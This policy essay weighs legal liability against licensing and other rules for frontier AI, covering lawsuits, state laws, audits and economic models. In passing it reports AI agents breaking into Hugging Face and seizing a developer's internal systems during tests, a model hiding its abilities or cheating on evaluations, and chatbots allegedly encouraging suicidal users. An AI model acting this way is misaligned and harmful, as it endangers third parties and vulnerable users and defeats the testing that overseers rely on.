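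Section 1714.46 bars a defence that companies had already tried. After the chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a customer about fares, the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and made the airline pay about C$800. Under the section, a company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was partly to blame.

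LASST must also show that it lost something itself. It claims that its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. That could be enough. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organisation can have standing under the Unfair Competition Law if it spends staff time responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, provided the work is not preparation for the lawsuit. The doctors' association in that case had spent at least 200 hours. The wildlife group in *Lujan* would have had a better chance under this rule than it had in federal court.

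The word "knowingly" may be a bigger obstacle, because barring the excuse that the AI acted alone does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses employees or officers of actual knowledge or "willful blindness", pointing to OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to set the agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. These decisions look like good evidence of carelessness, but it is much less clear whether they amount to knowledge.

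LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's computers without authorisation, either itself or through its agents. The law already forbids this, but a court can punish a company that disobeys an injunction for contempt without a new lawsuit. OpenAI responded that the Hugging Face incident was serious but that the suit is "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

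### Governments as plaintiffs

Public officials have an advantage over LASST because they do not have to show that they were injured themselves. By early August, fifteen state attorneys general had written to tell OpenAI to preserve everything related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. In California, a public nuisance is a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

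IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the remedies Bonta wants include court-ordered changes, the surrender of any profits from the misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, about three minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The total could be far higher if the court also counted misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each piece of misleading marketing.

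A ruling on Bonta's claims may take years. In 2000, California cities and counties began a public nuisance case against companies that had sold lead paint, and they settled it for $305 million in 2019.

Florida wants a faster remedy. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, accusing them of hiding ChatGPT's dangers from the public. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September he asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. According to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*, Bloomberg Law interpreted this as a request to require prior authorisation for new models.

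An injunction like that would turn a lawsuit about past harm into a licensing system for one company, run by a judge. Nonprofits went further on 12 November, when they asked a California court to freeze the development of advanced AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two other companies, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*. If legislatures do nothing, plaintiffs may ask courts to act as licensing agencies, even though defenders of permissionless experimentation usually recommend courts as the alternative to such an agency.

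The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in cannot have prompted it.

### Chatbots and injured users

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's developer, Character Technologies, as well as its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the technology. She claimed that the product was defective, and that the company was negligent and failed to warn families.

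In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. She was willing to treat the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, and she declined at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the Constitution. A contrary ruling on either point could have stopped many similar suits. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement compensated the families without a trial, but it left other companies without a ruling from a higher court and without knowing how much the families received.

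Character Technologies had begun changing its product much earlier. In the week of Garcia's lawsuit, it announced new protections for minors and messages directing users at risk to a suicide helpline. In December 2024, after another lawsuit, this one in Texas, it announced a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025, it said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, citing questions from regulators and recent news reports among its reasons.

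Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, making similar claims of defective design, negligence and failure to warn in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, the company's systems detected the danger but nobody acted on it. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

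On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It launched parental controls about five weeks later. It was also under pressure from state attorneys general. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta, California's attorney general, talked with Altman about children's safety and said he was encouraged by the company's response. The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* reports that Bonta was also looking into OpenAI's plan to restructure itself. That October, he and Delaware's attorney general allowed the restructuring on conditions that included safety commitments. Because OpenAI needed them to allow it, they were more like a licensing authority than like plaintiffs.

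Later suits involve people who never used the product. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son had killed her in Connecticut, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the killer's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

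The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT by November 2026. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

### Where AI companies have paid

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. This is the largest known payment by a frontier developer, and it was for copyright infringement rather than a safety failure. A judge had allowed the authors to sue as a class, and they did not have to prove their losses from each copy because American copyright law sets a minimum award per work. People harmed by an AI agent's carelessness usually have no minimum award and cannot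 sue as a class.

Bystanders have won a large award in a case over driver-assistance software. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked car in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The award shows a jury will punish a technology company for injuring strangers, but the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and by then Tesla had updated the software many times.

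### What made the companies change?

The dates give some idea of what part the courts played:

| Case | Harm | First lawsuit | First announced change | First payment or judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | February 2024 | October 2024 | October 2024 | Settlement agreed in January 2026 |
| Raine | April 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 | None before the change |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | September 2026 | August 2026 | None before the change |

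None of these companies waited for a judgment before making changes. In the chatbot cases, the changes came months after the deaths but around the time of the lawsuits, so the suits probably contributed a good deal. Lawsuits also bring publicity, because reporters, legislators and parents all see a grieving family and read pages of conversation at once. Nobody can separate a company's fear of paying damages from its fear of that coverage. Regulators seem to have been more important in Character Technologies' later decision to exclude minors from open-ended chats, since the company itself mentioned them.

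After the Hugging Face break-in, publicity and OpenAI's own caution probably mattered most. OpenAI announced its August pause before anyone had sued over it, though the attorneys general had already told the company to keep its documents. Customers may also have mattered, since a company that sells agents to businesses needs to avoid a reputation for losing control of them. But OpenAI's reported revenue kept rising, so there is little sign that customers left.

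An advocate of permissionless experimentation can reasonably regard this as success. Near misses led companies to investigate themselves, publish what they found and stop some of their most valuable work within weeks, before a regulator would have finished drafting a rule. The small role of payments does not necessarily count against liability either, because payments will be rare if the threat of having to pay works well.

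The facts also fit the opposite reading, that the threat of liability has done little to deter companies. A threat deters only if companies believe it, and so far they have seen an ideal plaintiff decline to sue, a leading chatbot case end in a private settlement, and a nonprofit go to court over its staff's lost hours. OpenAI's August measures did not prevent the September incident. Companies can also end voluntary pauses when they choose, whether or not outsiders are satisfied.

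OpenAI had another reason to act, which will not apply in every case. According to California's complaint, its agents also took control of critical systems inside OpenAI. The fault that let them attack Hugging Face therefore endangered the company's own business, and OpenAI would have needed to fix it even if no one could sue. Its prompt response is good evidence of how a developer behaves when its agents threaten the developer itself, but the slower changes after Sewell Setzer's death are a better guide to what happens when only other people are in danger.

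## Which rules could fill the gaps without requiring permission for everything?

Most gaps in liability have narrower remedies than requiring a licence for every new model. This table compares the main proposals, except for compulsory insurance and government cover for losses no company could pay.

| Rule | What it would improve | Freedom it costs | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | People notice harm and trace it | Some secrecy | State attorneys general |
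| Independent audits | Outsiders can check a company's claims | Access to records, plus the auditor's fee | In Illinois, the attorney general |
| Compulsory testing with liability | People learn of a danger before it does its worst | A delay before each release | A regulator and the courts |
| Private certification with legal protection | Safety standards keep up with the technology | None for developers, but victims lose some rights to sue | Private certifiers under government supervision |
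| Permission above a threshold | People avoid errors they could not survive | Developers of a few models must wait for approval | A licensing agency |
| Coordinated slowing | Courts and companies have time to react | Developers give up speed, and users wait longer | So far, only promises |
| White House accord and company frameworks | Companies notice their own mistakes | None | Mostly reputation |

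### Testing combined with liability

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, built an economic model to compare testing, official approval and liability. In the model, one company chooses how novel to make an AI product and sells it to N households. A more novel product is more useful, but its side effects on the public are harder to predict. The company charges households everything the product is worth to them. If u stands for that value and φ² for the harm to each household, measured on the same scale, the company wants to sell whenever

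φ² ≤ u,

because it suffers from the side effects only as much as one household does. Society, which includes all N households and the company, gains from the sale only if

(N + 1)φ² ≤ u.

If there were a million households, an unregulated company would be willing to sell a product that did up to a million times as much harm as good.

The model has two periods. In the first, the company can sell to everybody or try the product on a very small group. Either choice reveals the harm completely, and the company then decides whether to sell the product in the second period.

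Unlimited liability solves the problem, because a company that pays for all the harm makes the choices that are best for society. But Guerreiro and colleagues also consider limited liability, under which the company never pays more than its revenue from the product. Suppose a product would earn $1 billion and has a 10% chance of doing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, so nobody should sell it untested. But the company would pay at most $1 billion in damages, so it expects to make $0.9 billion by selling. It would expect to make the same amount if it tested the product first and withdrew it after a bad result, so it will skip the test if testing costs anything or delays sales.

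| Rule | What the company does | Average result for society |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability only | Sells without testing | Loses $4 billion |
| Compulsory testing only | Sells whatever the test shows | Loses $4 billion |
| Both | Sells only if the product is harmless | Gains $0.9 billion |

Limited liability works after a test because the company then knows whether its product is dangerous. If it is, the company knows that damages will take all the revenue, so its own small share of the harm is enough to stop it selling. Before the test, the company expects to pay the average of min(Nφ², u), which is less than the average harm to households, Nφ², because its liability is capped at u in the worst outcomes.

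Official approval also fails because a company can choose a worse design that still passes. Suppose a regulator approves any product that does more good than harm. One design would earn $1 billion and do $0.9 billion of harm, while another would earn $0.8 billion and do none. The regulator would approve either, so a company that pays no damages would choose the first, although society would gain eight times as much from the second.

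Testing with limited liability is not quite ideal even in the model, because it delays some products that are safe enough to release at once. But if a product will sell for two years and the test takes a month, the delay takes up only about 4% of that time. The company also doesn't need anyone's approval after the test, which should appeal to advocates of free experimentation.

This result holds only if tests reveal all the harm and cause almost none themselves. Neither is a safe assumption for frontier models. METR's specialists have trouble measuring what the latest models can do, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

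Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) changed some assumptions in a later version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* and reached a different conclusion. In the new model, a test leaves some uncertainty. If a test in the example reduced the chance of the $50 billion harm only from 10% to 5%, the expected harm would still be $2.5 billion. But the company would expect to pay just $50 million, so it would sell the product.

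The company also expects less harm from its product than the regulator does, and the regulator doesn't know how much less. Even unlimited liability then fails, because a company that believes its product is safe does not expect to pay damages. In this case, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator first decide whether the company must test the product, and then whether it may sell it.

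This policy gives the best possible result in the new model, but partly because of how Guerreiro and colleagues built the model. They evaluate results using the regulator's beliefs, so the regulator's excessive pessimism cannot count as a mistake. They also treat the product as fixed, which removes the earlier problem of companies designing riskier products. They still think liability works well where developers know much more than regulators, the two roughly agree about the danger, and courts can make developers pay.

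### Disclosure and incident reports

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. California's law also protects whistleblowers, according to Nolan's *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (2025). New York's law and the Illinois law, which was signed in July 2026, take effect in January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three laws follow the same basic template, so a company that complies with one has done much of the work needed to comply with the others.

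Illinois also deals with part of the problem of secret models. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours. A deadline like this can speed up reporting only after a company has discovered an incident.

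The main objection is that companies may stop looking for problems they would have to report, and California's use of OpenAI's own reports against it will not reassure them. American aviation law compromises by keeping official accident reports out of damages suits while letting victims use the facts investigators collected. A similar rule for AI would protect a company's frank discussion of what went wrong but still let a victim find out which agent entered which computer.

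The penalties are also small. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and a company owes at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The $3 million fine is less than 0.005% of OpenAI's reported annual revenue. The law may therefore do more good by giving victims and journalists reports they can use than by fining companies that withhold them.

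### Independent audits

From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no such rule. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from trusting companies' documents to checking them.

An audit can create false assurance. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, not whether its models are safe. A developer could write a weak safety plan, follow it perfectly and pass. Politicians and customers might then worry less than they should, and the company could show the result to a jury.

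The company also chooses and pays its auditor, who will want to be hired again. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of these factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less. A state could assign and pay auditors of AI companies in the same way, though it would have far fewer qualified people to choose from.

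California has not gone that far. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The registry helps a company's customers identify a reputable auditor, but the company can still choose the registered auditor most likely to give it a favorable audit.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

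Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers that opt in. Certification would protect developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of AI. The private bodies could revise their standards faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and nobody would need a certificate to release a model.

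Lawyers call this kind of protection a safe harbour, and it can weaken deterrence. Suppose a certified developer discovers that it could spend $20 million to prevent misuse expected to cause $80 million of harm, but the certifier's standards do not mention the problem. The developer would spend the money if it had to pay for the harm, but the safe harbour lets it save $20 million by doing nothing. Certifiers might also compete to be lenient, because developers would choose among them.

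A government could withdraw its authorisation from a lax certifier, which partly answers the second objection. Defenders can answer the first by saying that developers would not volunteer for inspection without some reward. That trade is reasonable if courts would rarely have held the developer responsible anyway, as with a burglar's use of electricity, but not if the developer could easily have prevented the misuse.

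An early version of California's Senate Bill 813 proposed a bargain of this kind, giving certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. In January 2026 the bill still proposed a new state commission on AI safety (California Senate Rules Committee, 2026). Governor Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits both the commission and the safe harbour. An existing state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", whose fees must not depend on the results of their assessments. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that meets the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can therefore show the jury that it passed, but the victim can still argue that the auditor missed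 the danger.

American courts generally treat compliance with official safety standards in much the same way. The final version preserves the incentive that a safe harbour would have weakened, but gives developers less reason to volunteer. Capture remains possible because the groups that advise on the standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. It would be hard to write sensible standards if either group were missing.

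### Permission above a threshold

A legislature could require permission only for the most dangerous models, if it could find a good way to identify them. The state disclosure laws apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Computing power is easy to measure, but a fixed threshold goes out of date. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer four years from now could match a model at today's threshold with one sixty-fourth of the computing power, and a licensing rule with the same threshold would not cover the new model.

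A capability threshold would depend on what a model can do, such as give usable help to someone making a dangerous virus. Such a model is dangerous even if it took little computing power to train. But the agency would have to test each model before deciding whether it needed a licence, so even developers of harmless models might have to wait. A model might also hide its abilities during testing or cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The agency could choose which models to test by how much computing power was used to train them, then require permission only for those with dangerous capabilities. This would still miss small models with dangerous capabilities, which liability would have to cover.

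To cover agents that escape during training or tests, the rule would also have to apply before the company used the model internally. That would make it much more intrusive, because officials would decide which experiments a company may run in its own buildings. However, the break-ins of 2026 show that such experiments can affect strangers.

Classical liberals will worry most about regulatory capture and political favouritism. A legislature could reduce these dangers by publishing the criteria, letting developers appeal to a court, and making the law expire unless legislators renew it. It could also let a developer go ahead if the agency missed a deadline, though American experience with drug approval suggests that officials make more mistakes when working to deadlines. These measures would not make an agency fully independent of a determined president.

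In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets federal officials examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). That is short compared with drug approval, which can take years. But the government kept the details confidential, and in September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy is a serious fault on classical-liberal principles, because a company that does not know the rules cannot tell whether officials are treating it like its rivals.

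### Slowing down together

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies.
2. The companies would coordinate the pace of progress.
3. Governments would cooperate worldwide.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

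A slowdown would give feedback more time to work. If the length of tasks AI can do doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow about 23-fold during a three-year lawsuit rather than 512-fold. If every company had to keep the same pace, a careful company also wouldn't lose customers by waiting, which liability cannot guarantee.

A country with a lead in AI can slow down a little without losing it. A long American pause, however, might let China take the lead, because rivals abroad would usually be expected to carry on and Chinese companies already publish models that score fairly close to the best American ones. The ozone treaty shows that governments can restrain a whole industry when it has few producers and governments can check on one another. Large data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell what a company is training in them.

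Coordination can also harm competition at home. Adam Smith warned in 1776 that meetings between people in the same trade tend to end in "a conspiracy against the public". An agreement between competitors to delay better products could break American antitrust law unless the government exempted it, and the leading companies might use an exemption to hold back newcomers or keep prices high. The first of Amodei's steps avoids this problem because one company can admit evaluators without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

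### What enforces a voluntary promise?

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the four layers of control in this one-page document:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and prevents them from hacking other systems.
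- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outsider checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives the reports.

The chief executive of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign.

No court can enforce the accord, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can decide how strict its own testing will be.

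Other laws may give the promises some indirect force. After contaminated ice cream killed three people in 2015, a shareholder sued the directors of the manufacturer, Blue Bell. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court let the suit go ahead, partly because the board had no committee responsible for food safety. Directors of an AI company who ignored their new safety committee's reports might face a similar claim. But directors owe this duty of oversight to the company and its shareholders, so any damages would go to the company rather than to the people its models had harmed. A company that advertised an audit that never took place could also face a claim for deceiving its customers.

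Companies' safety frameworks used to depend entirely on goodwill, and Anthropic's dropped promise to pause shows how little that guarantees. California now requires large developers to publish their frameworks and put them into practice, so a developer that ignores its own framework can break the law. This makes it harder to break a promise quietly, but developers still decide what to promise, and they can weaken their frameworks as long as they publish the change with a justification.

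Companies can adopt voluntary measures within weeks, and legislators can copy those that work. According to the accord, it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. But legislators may take the signatures as a reason to wait.

### What a classical liberal can accept

Rules requiring disclosure, incident reports and audits fit this approach best. They help courts and customers find out what happened, while letting the company decide what to build. Mill accepted warning labels and a register of poison buyers for similar reasons. A classical liberal might still object to the cost for small firms. The $500 million revenue threshold for audits in Illinois largely avoids that problem.

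Compulsory testing is harder to classify. A company has to test its product before selling it, but does not have to persuade an official that the product is safe. If an official can keep rejecting the test as inadequate, however, the company in effect needs permission to sell. To keep testing compatible with permissionless experimentation, the law would have to define in advance what counts as a test and let the company sell once it had published the result.

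Requiring permission for models above a threshold abandons the default of permissionless experimentation for those models. Wildavsky and Thierer both allowed such exceptions, so an advocate of that default can accept one where testers have shown a particular danger from which people could not recover. Their arguments do not support licensing a model merely because it is large or its maker is unpopular.

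A broad safe harbour leaves developers free to experiment but removes the liability that was supposed to justify that freedom. Ball's narrower version is easier to defend, provided developers still pay damages for harm they could have prevented cheaply.

A company that slows down on its own, or asks others to do the same, is only using its freedom. But a government that imposes a pace on everyone restrains even developers who have harmed nobody and whose models may be safe. Supporters of an imposed pace could reply that Mill's principle allows society to prevent harm as well as punish it. They would then have to show that the speed of development endangers other people, not just that some models do.
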